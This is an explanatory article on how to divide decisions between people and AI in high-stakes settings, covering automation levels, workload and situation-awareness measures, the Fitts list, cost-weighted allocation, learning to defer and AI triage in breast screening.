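# Dividing judgments between people and AI in high-stakes decisions

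## What is being divided, and how it is measured

Function allocation is the design decision about which parts of a task people do and which parts machines do. A function is any piece of work needed to reach a system's goals, whether a person or a machine does it. Examples are holding an aircraft at its altitude, noticing that a patient is getting worse, and deciding whether to shut down a reactor. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have argued about function allocation since 1951. Some hold that designers should settle the division in advance. Others want it to shift while the work goes on, and a third group thinks that dividing work task by task is the wrong way to design such systems. Hospitals that buy diagnostic software now face the same decision, as do AI companies that use some AI systems to monitor others.

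In a fixed allocation, designers set the division beforehand and it does not change during the work. In an adaptive allocation, the system changes the division during the work in response to events, the operator's performance or the operator's state. The condition that sets off the change is called the trigger. In an adaptable allocation, the operator makes the change. Usage varies. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, uses "static" for fixed and applies "adaptive" to any division that shifts according to some criterion, whether a person or a computer has the authority to shift it.

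Inagaki's main example is the cockpit. Pilots usually control both the course and the height of the aircraft during takeoff. In the climb they may keep the course and let automation manage the height, in cruise they often hand over both, and during descent they may take either one back. If the division had to stay the same for the entire flight, designers would have four options: automate neither function, only the course, only the height, or both. Inagaki finds none of the four practical. However, a designer could still decide beforehand on a different division for each phase, so the example is a stronger argument against a single division for the whole flight than against deciding beforehand. The allocation here is adaptable because the pilots make the changes themselves. It would be adaptive if the autopilot took over the height when it detected that the pilot's responses had slowed.

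In both cases the pilot and autopilot trade control, with only one of them handling the function at any moment. People and machines can also share control by working on the same function at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system adds a little force to a driver's steering.

### Levels, stages and degree of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which examined how people operate undersea vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. Much of this work is supervisory control, in which a machine runs by itself for short periods and within limits while a person gives it orders, monitors it and steps in when necessary. For example, an operator might order an arm to unscrew a nut, watch the arm work, and take over manually if the grip slips.

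Their scale has ten levels. In the simplified version that Inagaki reproduces, the computer offers no help at level 1 and the person does everything. At level 4 it suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. If a distracted operator doesn't respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

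In a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan wrote that he and Verplank had meant the scale to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. They had never intended the levels as guidance for designers, though many readers took them that way.

A single number also describes some systems badly, because a machine might do all of the noticing but leave every decision to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore distinguished four stages of automation, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Inagaki gives examples of each from aviation. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the aircraft's systems may delay the fire bell until the plane has climbed to a height such as 400 feet, to avoid distracting the crew. This automates the gathering stage, and it controls what the pilots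 know. A terrain warning system automates analysis when it compares the aircraft's position and path with a map of the ground and colours the dangerous areas red. A collision-avoidance system automates the choice of action when it tells the pilots to climb. It is at level 4 because pilots may disregard the advice if they are certain it is wrong, and the system cannot fly the manoeuvre itself.

Other researchers divide the work differently. Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), separated monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, so that generating options is a function of its own. The four-stage version above is more convenient for following a single case from beginning to end. The table follows a patient on a hospital ward who is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It shows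 how the hospital could give a machine a little or a lot of authority at each stage.

| Stage | Little machine authority | Much machine authority |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A monitor displays pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and a nurse watches for changes | Software scans the readings and flags the deteriorating patient |
| Analysing it | Software lists several possible causes | Software gives one diagnosis, sepsis |
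| Choosing an action | Software lists the available treatments | Software selects a drug and dose, and the order goes ahead unless a physician objects |
| Carrying it out | A nurse sets the infusion pump | The pump starts the drug and adjusts the flow by itself |

The level of automation can differ from one stage to the next. A hospital could automate diagnosis completely and leave the choice of treatment entirely to a physician, who might know that the patient reacted badly to a drug last year or does not want aggressive care. It could also have a physician make the diagnosis and software choose the treatment. But the stages are not fully independent, because a physician who chooses a treatment based on the machine's diagnosis inherits any mistake in that diagnosis.

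Levels and stages together determine the degree of automation, which is how much the machine does overall. The degree rises when the machine gains authority within a stage or when automation extends to a later stage. Researchers can therefore rank many pairs of systems by degree. For example, software that recommends a diagnosis and a treatment has a higher degree of automation than software that recommends only the same diagnosis.

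Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked by degree of automation. For example, one hospital's software might make the diagnosis without consulting anyone but play no part in treatment, while another's offers tentative diagnoses and then a list of treatments. The first has more authority at an earlier stage and the second reaches a later stage, and there is no common unit for weighing one against the other. Degree of automation can therefore rank some systems above others, but it cannot show that one is twice as automated as another. Researchers have mostly used it to study whether people lose awareness, and the ability to take over, as machines do more, and a ranking is enough for that.

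### Workload

Workload is the mental demand that a task places on a person. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988), Hart and Staveland defined it as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. By this definition, workload depends on the task, the circumstances and the person's skill, so an alarm that overwhelms a trainee may barely trouble a nurse with twenty years on the ward.

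Their questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, has become the standard way to measure it. During a task or straight afterwards, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance (where 0 is good and 100 is poor). Six items make 15 possible pairs, and for each pair people also pick the item that contributes more to their workload. *An examination of the interrelationships among NASA-TLX dimensions utilizing the DEMATEL method* describes the weighting: the number of times a person picks an item, divided by 15, is that item's weight. If *r* is the rating of an item and *n* the number of times the person picked it, the overall score is

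$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} n_i r_i$$

If a nurse rates mental demand at 80, time pressure at 70, effort at 60, frustration at 40, performance at 30 and physical demand at 10, and picks them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times respectively, her score is 970 divided by 15, or about 65. Many researchers now skip the paired comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives her 48. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, a study in which critical care nurses tried out infusion pumps, used this shorter "raw" form. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the two forms. The raw form was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded that researchers could apparently choose either.

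Neither form has an outside standard. Hart and Staveland conceded that there is no "actual" workload to check a rating against, and that people forget much of what a task felt like from one moment to the next. Ratings also shift with what the person did just before. No one has established a general "redline", a score above which workload is too high. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviews experiments with a standard test in which people do several cockpit-like tasks at once. Across 19 articles, the average score was 25 for easy versions and 63 for hard ones, but the easy versions ranged from 10 to 56 and the hard ones from 45 to 77, so a score of 50 could have come from either. Comparisons are safest within one experiment, between conditions that the same people have rated.

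Workload ratings also don't always match performance. Someone may do a difficult job well but find it exhausting. Hart points out that watching for rare events can produce very high ratings even though it seems undemanding, because boredom is hard to bear. Automation may therefore not lighten work as expected, since it often replaces doing a task with watching a machine do it.

Researchers can also measure workload without self-report by giving the operator a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and recording how quickly and reliably the operator responds. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task leaves little spare capacity. The method works only if both tasks compete for the same mental resources. Perceiving and reasoning appear to draw on different resources from selecting and making a movement, so a physician might press the button just as quickly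 and reliably even as a diagnosis becomes much harder. Because the second task can also interfere with the first, researchers use this method mostly in simulators. Some researchers instead measure bodily signals such as heart rate, though these respond to stress as well as workload.

### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley called these three parts perception, comprehension and projection in a model she published in 1995. A nurse has perception if she sees that a patient's blood pressure is falling, comprehension if she understands that the cause is sepsis, and projection if she expects the kidneys to fail unless someone acts.

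Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies. All 14 referred to Endsley's model, but researchers still disagree about what situation awareness is. Moens and colleagues quote Sarter and Woods's objection that the term is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Other critics hold that awareness belongs to the whole system of people, tools and displays. If they are right, questioning one operator will capture only part of it.

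Questioning the operator is nevertheless the most widely validated method. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, researchers freeze a simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, blank the displays, ask about the situation and compare the answers with what was true at that moment. *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training for situational awareness* used this approach in a trial of training for trauma care. The researchers stopped the scenario at minutes 3, 7 and 11 and used 17 true-or-false items: seven on perception, four on comprehension and six on projection. Set times make the procedure easier to run, but participants may learn when to expect a freeze, which random timing helps prevent.

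Asking people how aware they feel is much easier, but their self-ratings mostly fail to correlate with SAGAT scores and seem to reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. Self-ratings would therefore be a poor way to identify operators who have lost track without knowing it, who are the most important to find.

The case for SAGAT rests heavily on two reviews by Endsley, who also devised the technique. Moens and colleagues report her finding that SAGAT detected a difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies where theory predicted one, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. These figures are high, but they depend on the predicted differences being real, so they show agreement with theory as much as accuracy. Evidence on whether SAGAT gives consistent results is more limited. In one study of nursing students, a standard index of how closely scores on the questions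 correlate ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where researchers usually look for at least 0.70.

SAGAT covers only what the researchers thought to ask, and a machine may fail in a way that nobody wrote a question about. It also tests only what operators remember, so they get no credit for knowing where to find information. An alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, asks its questions while the work continues and the displays stay visible. It detected predicted differences in only 64% of studies, and operators can put off answering until they are less busy. Researchers still dispute whether the freezes in SAGAT disturb people's performance, although Endsley found no such effect in the 11 studies that had checked.

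Researchers cannot freeze the work in a real operating theatre, so most SAGAT evidence comes from simulators. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, 2025) tested recordings of the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen as measures that would not interrupt the work.

Hart found studies in which situation awareness and workload rose together, studies in which one rose as the other fell, and studies with no relation between them, so measuring workload alone does not establish whether the operator still understands what is going on. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance, which is not strong enough for one to stand in for the other. An operator may understand a situation and still handle it badly, or may lose track of it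 while a reliable machine keeps the results good.

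## The case for fixed allocation by comparing abilities

The simplest way to divide a task is to decide, before anyone builds the system, whether a person or a machine would perform each function better, and assign it accordingly. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), designers start with what the system has to achieve and work backwards to the functions it needs. They then predict, from theory or from experiments with a simulated system, whether automation or a person would perform each function more reliably and economically.

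If the division is settled early, staff can train for it, designers can test it before lives depend on it, and nobody has to work out during an emergency who is in charge of what.

### The 1951 list

The best-known version of this comparison comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951), an 84-page report that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited. He and nine co-authors wrote it for the Air Navigation Development Board, to guide research on a future system for controlling air traffic in the United States. They wanted a general answer to the question of how to split responsibility between people and machines. Their answer included eleven statements, now known as the Fitts list, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint in full.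 In slightly shortened form, they are:

| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
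| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling relevant facts at the right time | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Inductive reasoning is inferring a general rule from particular cases, while deductive reasoning is working out what follows from things already known. An air traffic controller who notices that flights from one airport tend to run late in a west wind is reasoning inductively. Calculating when two aircraft on known courses will meet is deductive reasoning.

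Later researchers nicknamed the list "MABA–MABA", for "men are better at, machines are better at". Designers who took it literally would automate everything in the right-hand column and leave the rest to people. But Fitts and his co-authors compared people only with "present-day machines" and admitted that they could not foresee what engineers would build later. They also recognised that cost, technical feasibility, training and maintaining people's skills might affect the decision.

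Fitts and his co-authors also worried about the people monitoring the machines. In passages that de Winter and Dodou quote, they urged "great caution" in assuming that someone can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. A controller who did not understand the traffic just before an emergency cannot make intelligent decisions during it. A pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand. They therefore wanted controllers to have active work to keep them alert and in practice.

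This advice conflicts with a literal reading of the list. If controllers have to keep active to be able to take over, it may be right to leave them a function that a machine performs better.

### The list as a theory, and the missing data

De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review in which practitioners still used the list, or some variant of it, more than any other method of function allocation. They defend it as a scientific theory, meant to explain the decisions designers have already made rather than to guide new ones. They argue that it meets six standards for a good theory: its assumptions are plausible, its explanation fits what psychologists know, people can understand it, it is simple, it describes existing systems well, and it applies to new ones.

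For De Winter and Dodou, the most important regularity is that designers automate a function when a machine surpasses people at it, and otherwise have no reason to. Existing systems mostly fit this pattern. Machines usually collect the data and handle routine control, while operators diagnose problems, plan and decide. Critics had complained that the list leaves out fatigue, job satisfaction, the organisation and many other factors. De Winter and Dodou reply that models with more variables apply to fewer situations. One such model calculates a driver's workload from age, speed and the curve of the road to time the messages on a car's displays. It may do this precisely, but it offers little help with dividing work in a hospital.

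Their defence supports the list more as a description than as advice. Even if hospitals generally automate whatever software does better than nurses, they could be wrong to do so. The theory is also hard to refute, because "better" can refer to precision, power, speed or cost. Whether a designer gives a task to a person or a machine, the one chosen is usually better in some respect.

Comparing abilities for a new system requires performance data, but Price complained in *The allocation of functions in systems* (1985) that these data do not exist. Designers would have to know how well a person and a machine each perform the same function under the same conditions. Often the machine has not been built yet, and the person's performance depends on training, tiredness and the other demands of the job. Price also pointed out that the list ignores functions that both do equally well, or that neither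 does well. Even with perfect data, a comparison would not be useful in these cases.

By 1962 Fitts himself doubted the list, writing that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list" and calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He also argued that if psychologists understood exactly how people perform a function, engineers could presumably build a machine to do it at least as well. An item would therefore stay in the human column only as long as psychologists failed to explain it. Engineers have since trained machines to recognise faces and write programs without first finding out how people do either. In 1963 the industrial psychologist Nehemiah Jordan raised a related objection, that if designers can compare people with machines, then machines can replace those people.

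### Weighing errors by their cost

Being right more often is not enough when some mistakes are much worse than others. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, therefore compared people and machines by expected value, the average result of many decisions. Their method applies to failure-detection tasks. It requires knowing how often the person and the machine each miss real failures and raise false alarms, how common failures are, and how much good or harm right and wrong decisions do.

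Let *p* be the proportion of cases in which something is really wrong, *m* the chance of missing it, and *f* the chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. If a miss costs *C*<sub>m</sub>, a false alarm costs *C*<sub>f</sub> and correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost per case is

$$E = p\,m\,C_m + (1-p)\,f\,C_f$$

Designers calculate this for the person and for the machine, and give the function to whichever has the lower cost. For a machine that raises fewer false alarms than a person but misses more real failures, the machine should get the function only if

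$$(1-p)(f_{\text{person}}-f_{\text{machine}})\,C_f \;>\; p\,(m_{\text{machine}}-m_{\text{person}})\,C_m$$

The left side is what the machine saves in routine cases. The right side is the probability of a failure, times the extra chance that the machine misses it, times the loss from missing it.

Suppose a hospital must decide whether a nurse or software should screen patients for sepsis. Of 10,000 patients, 100 have it. The nurse misses 5% of these cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of the other patients. The software misses 15% of the cases but raises a false alarm for only 2% of the other patients. A false alarm counts as a loss of one unit, for a blood test and some of a physician's time, and a missed case counts as a loss of 200.

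| | Nurse | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 990 | 198 |
| All errors | 995 | 213 |
| Total cost | 1,990 | 3,198 |

The software is right for 98% of patients and the nurse for 90%. The nurse is still the better choice, because the software misses ten more cases, and this does more harm than its 792 fewer false alarms prevent. The software would be better if a missed case did less harm than about 79 false alarms. It would also be better on a ward where fewer than about 4 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, because there would be few cases to miss. The same software could therefore be the right choice for minor surgery and the wrong one for intensive care. A hospital could go further and choose between the nurse and the software case by case.

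Before rejecting the software, the hospital should try it at a more sensitive setting. If it then missed 7 cases and raised 500 false alarms, its weighted error total would fall to 1,900, slightly below the nurse's. Any pair of error rates reflects a choice about how readily to raise the alarm, so designers should compare the nurse with the software at its best setting.

The calculation handles unequal mistakes much better than the Fitts list does, but it needs even more of the data that Price found missing. It also treats the nurse's error rates as fixed. If she stops screening patients because the software does it, she may miss more than 5% on the day it breaks down, the problem Fitts and his co-authors warned about.

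### The list at the end of 2026

Machines are now better at several things that people did better in 1951. Electronic detectors can register single particles of light, and computers store far more than anyone can remember. It is less clear that machines are better at recalling the relevant fact at the right time, because experienced staff know much about their workplace that nobody has written down. According to the 1951 report, no one had built a machine that reasons inductively. Machine learning systems now do this routinely by finding general patterns in examples.

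The ability to improvise and use flexible procedures is harder to score. Some of the best evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also attempted. It summarises the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested. Work of that length requires a model to change its approach when something fails, so people no longer have a clear advantage in improvising.

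However, a 50% success rate is far too low for most high-stakes functions, and a time horizon does not show the length of task a model can complete reliably. METR also cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the people in the comparison are closer to new hires or outside contractors than to professionals who know the job. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and AI agents did worse on messier ones.

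METR's data are about as close as anyone has come to what Price wanted, but the measurements of human performance are still uncertain. METR's original analysis treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The rate of improvement barely changed in any version of the analysis, so it is much better established than the level models have reached.

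Ability also varies within a single line of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for agents doing its own research. The agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. A designer who listed all "AI research" or "flexible procedures" under either people or AI would be wrong about much of that work.

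Computers' ability to perceive patterns is similarly uneven. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou could already cite computers that recognised faces better than people under certain conditions. Yet Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found that leading models still make mistakes on pictures that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a group of coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.

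For now, people still seem to have better judgment than AI. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are narrow tests, and the first depended on the opinion of METR's own staff, but they fit a broader pattern. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks whose answers a computer can check. This is much harder for choices such as which line of research to pursue.

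But people may also judge poorly. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence that examiners disagree widely with one another and with their own earlier marks. In a British clinical examination for physicians, the examiner's strictness was enough to change about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. In a study of computing courses, 28 graders using the same marking guide showed almost no agreement. A machine with poor judgment could still be the better choice for such work, and finding out would require testing the people as carefully as the machine.

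Designers rarely compare the abilities of people and machines before leaving decisions to people. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review of 123 sources written with nuclear power in mind, found that few mentioned the Fitts list by name. Yet nearly all the sources that discussed how to keep people involved favored leaving decisions to them, which the review attributes to machines' lack of judgment and expertise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise reports that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to release a system. This shows that people have the authority at OpenAI, but not that they judge better than a model would.

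Most of the list's claims about machines have held up. Machines are still better than people at working quickly, applying force, storing information briefly and doing many things at once. Their lead in deduction has grown. For example, AI has contributed to computer-checked work on the Riemann hypothesis and on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

Language models can be surprisingly inconsistent at routine work. An ordinary program gives the same output for the same input, whereas a language model may answer a simple question correctly and then get it wrong on the next attempt. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. The best five answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

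The exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because every group was built from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Even so, a small error rate matters in repetitive work. A model that is right 97% of the time would make about 30 mistakes in 1,000 routine checks, and if the mistakes were random, it would get four checks in a row right only 89% of the time. Designers in 1951 could assume that a machine would be rigid but dependable. A language model is much more flexible and less dependable, so it may do better at a varied task that someone checks afterwards than at a simple one that has to be right every time.

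### How long a fixed division lasts

METR estimates that the time horizons of AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year. In March 2025, the best models could complete tasks that take people about an hour. A hospital or company that divided its software work between people and AI based on a comparison from that month would have needed to divide it again long before the end of 2026.

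The trend in AI abilities is a poor guide to when a particular function will pass from people to AI, which makes it hard for designers to plan for the machine they expect rather than the one they have. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30, but beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

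Institutions are slow to update their guidance on dividing work between people and machines. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current guidance on reviewing function allocation dates from 2012, and its main technical basis is a report from 1983. Such delays are a serious problem when a supplier can replace the model behind a product every few months, though they do less harm when the machine is a valve controller that will behave the same way for thirty years.

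Designers can still revise a fixed allocation between versions of the machine. The hospital in the example could keep sepsis screening with its nurses and record what would justify switching to the software. If false alarms stayed the same, the software would become the better choice once it missed no more than 8 of the 100 cases. The hospital could apply the same reasoning to later models by updating the figures.

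Those figures are hard to get quickly. To measure a miss rate of around 10% to within three percentage points, the hospital would need about 400 cases of sepsis, which means seeing about 40,000 patients. By then, the supplier might have replaced the software twice. Running each new version on old patient records would be much faster. This works for spotting sepsis in a set of readings, but less well for choosing treatments, because old records cannot show how patients would have responded to a drug they never received.

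Reversing a change to the division is also harder than making it. The hospital could hand screening to new software overnight. If the next version was worse, the hospital would need nurses who could still do the job, and after two years without practice they might perform worse than they did in the figures that justified the original decision.

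## Routing each case to the person or the model

Comparing average error rates leads to choosing either the nurse or the software for every patient on the ward, even though the nurse may screen some patients better and the software others. Many machine learning researchers therefore allocate individual cases instead of whole functions. This approach, case routing, sends each case to whichever of the two will probably handle it better.

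The earliest methods considered only the model. In rejection learning, which dates from the 1950s, a model gives no answer when its confidence is too low, and the case goes to someone else. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that this ignores how accurate the other person is. They imagined a model that often misses melanomas without pigment and passes these cases to a doctor who misses even more of them. The patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. Their alternative, learning to defer, hands over cases based on the person's strengths and weaknesses as well as the model's. The two methods give the same result only if the person does equally well on every case.

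### The deferral rule

Learning to defer uses a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which decides who handles the case. For each case:

1. The classifier estimates the probability of each possible answer from the recorded information, *x*.
2. These probabilities give the expected loss of the classifier's best decision, which is the average harm that such decisions cause.
3. The rejector estimates the expected loss if the person decides instead, and adds the cost of the person's time, *c*(*x*).
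4. The case goes to the person if this total is lower than the classifier's expected loss.

As a formula, the rule is to defer when

$$L_{\text{model}}(x) \;>\; L_{\text{person}}(x) + c(x)$$

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, allowed for such a cost. They also proved that when human time is free and all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer to the person whenever they are at least as likely as the model to be right.

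In the sepsis example, a missed case counts as a loss of 200 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. Suppose each assessment by the nurse adds a loss of 0.2. If *p* is the probability of sepsis, the expected loss is 1 − *p* from raising the alarm and 200*p* from not raising it, so the software should raise the alarm when *p* is above about 0.5%. The nurse's usual error rates are still 5% for missed cases and 10% for false alarms, but she misses 40% of cases among patients who, like Patient D, take a drug that suppresses fever.

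| Patient | Probability of sepsis | Software's decision | Software's expected loss | Nurse's expected loss plus her time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04% | No alarm | 0.08 | 0.30 | Software |
| B | 2% | Alarm | 0.98 | 0.50 | Nurse |
| C | 60% | Alarm | 0.40 | 6.24 | Software |
| D | 2% | Alarm | 0.98 | 1.90 | Software |

The total expected loss is 2.44 if the software handles all four patients, 8.94 if the nurse does, and 1.96 with routing. Patients B and D have the same probability of sepsis, so a rule based only on the software's confidence would treat them alike.

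If the nurse's errors are independent of the software's, asking her for a second opinion on patient C would waste her time. Even if she found no sepsis, combining her judgment with the software's estimate would lower the probability of sepsis only to about 8%. That is still far above 0.5%, so the alarm would go ahead anyway.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, found that an expert's knowledge can often fail to improve a decision. They paired a chest X-ray model with five radiologists and looked at the tenth of cases where a radiologist and the model disagreed most. When all errors counted equally, the radiologist's opinion could not have improved the decision in about 11% of these cases. When a false positive counted five times as much as a false negative, the figure was 97%, even though the radiologists knew just as much.

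### Training a model to defer

Mozannar and Sontag's method treats "defer" as one more answer that the model can give, alongside the possible diagnoses. Training requires past cases with the recorded information, the correct answer *y* and the expert's own decision *m*. If *q* is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, the training loss for one case is

$$\ell = -\log q_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

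The first term is small when the model puts a high probability on the correct diagnosis. The second applies only if the expert was right, and is small when the model puts a high probability on deferring. Because the probabilities add up to one, a higher probability on deferring leaves less for the diagnoses. At the minimum, the probability on "defer" is proportional to the expert's chance of being right, and the probability on each diagnosis is proportional to the chance that it is correct. Choosing the option with the highest probability therefore follows the deferral rule.

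Training the classifier and the rejector together also lets the classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple classifier that cannot fit two groups of patients at once, and an expert who is perfect on the larger group. If the classifier is trained on everyone, it does badly on both groups. If it is trained together with the rejector, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit only the smaller one.

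### When people choose what to hand over

Often the person decides which cases go to the model, as when a driver turns on an automated driving system. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement for algorithmic delegates, which are AI systems that act for someone who does not review their choices. People lack some of the information that bears on whether to delegate, so when cases look the same to them, they have to hand over all of them or none.

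The paper's main example has 16 equally likely cases. It can represent a purchase through an AI shopping agent, where each number in the table is the highest price worth paying. The person knows the row, which is how much she wants the item, and the agent knows the column, which is the state of the market.

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
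| Need 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Need 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Need 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The loss is the square of the error. The person is always right about need 3. For each of the other needs, her best answer is the row's average of 12, so her average loss over the whole table is 204. An agent designed to work alone would answer with the average of each column, for a loss of 202. If she keeps need 3 and delegates the rest, the loss falls to 54.5.

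The agent can be designed better because nobody will ever delegate need 3. An agent that uses each column's average over the other three rows reduces the team's loss to 5.3. Its loss working alone would be 268, so a company that chose its agent by testing each one alone would reject the one that works better in the team.

The person still can't route every case correctly. With the first agent, she would do better to keep the case with need 1 in market 1, where her offer of 12 is closer to the correct 8 than the agent's 14. But she can't tell this case from the other three in the row, and the agent is better on the row as a whole, so she delegates all four.

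Greenwood and colleagues proved that finding the best agent for users to delegate to is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem. A designer can instead retrain the agent on the cases that users delegate, see which ones they delegate next, and repeat. This often worked quite well in simulations, though it does not always find the best agent. The analysis assumes that users know how well the agent performs on each kind of case they can recognise, but new users will not know this.

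### Knowledge outside the record

Missing information also limits the rejector, the software that routes each case to the person or the model. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, proved that a rejector minimises errors only if it has enough information to distinguish the cases where the person is better from those where the model is better. A person can outperform the best possible model of the recorded data only by using information outside the record, which the rejector also lacks.

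Suppose the software is right about 80% of patients with a certain set of readings. The nurse is right about 95% of those she looked after yesterday and 60% of the others, but the record does not show which patients she looked after. If the two groups are equally large, her average is 77.5%, so the rule leaves all of these patients to the software. Sending her only the patients she looked after yesterday would raise overall accuracy to 87.5%.

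Routing therefore works least well where there is most reason to keep a person involved. Nalisnick and colleagues add that if a rejector, the component that decides who handles each case, can predict precisely when the person is right, it may capture so much of her expertise that she is no longer needed. The hospital could let the nurse claim patients she knows, but she would not know which of them the software would handle better.

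Case routing also gives each case entirely to the person or the model, although the two can share a decision. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,600 people played a wildfire game. Players who chose from a list of moves shortened by an AI system did better than unaided players and better than the AI alone.

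### Evidence from breast screening

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Most women screened do not have cancer, so AI could save a lot of work by clearing the clearly normal exams. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports a test of this idea on old mammograms. The AI alone found 84.6% of the cancers, and the average radiologist found 87.2%. When the AI cleared the exams it classed as normal and helped radiologists with the rest, they found 89.8% together, with fewer false positives. An AI that is worse than people on average can therefore still improve results if it handles the right cases.

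The best prospective evidence comes from the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain. It covered 31,301 women who had routine mammograms between 2022 and 2024, according to the Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that 17,333 of the exams were ordinary mammograms and 13,968 used tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

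The researchers assessed every exam under two strategies. In one, two radiologists read it in the usual way. In the other, the AI declared low-risk exams normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports the results:

| | Standard double reading | AI clears low-risk exams |
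|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Exams that radiologists read | All | About a third |

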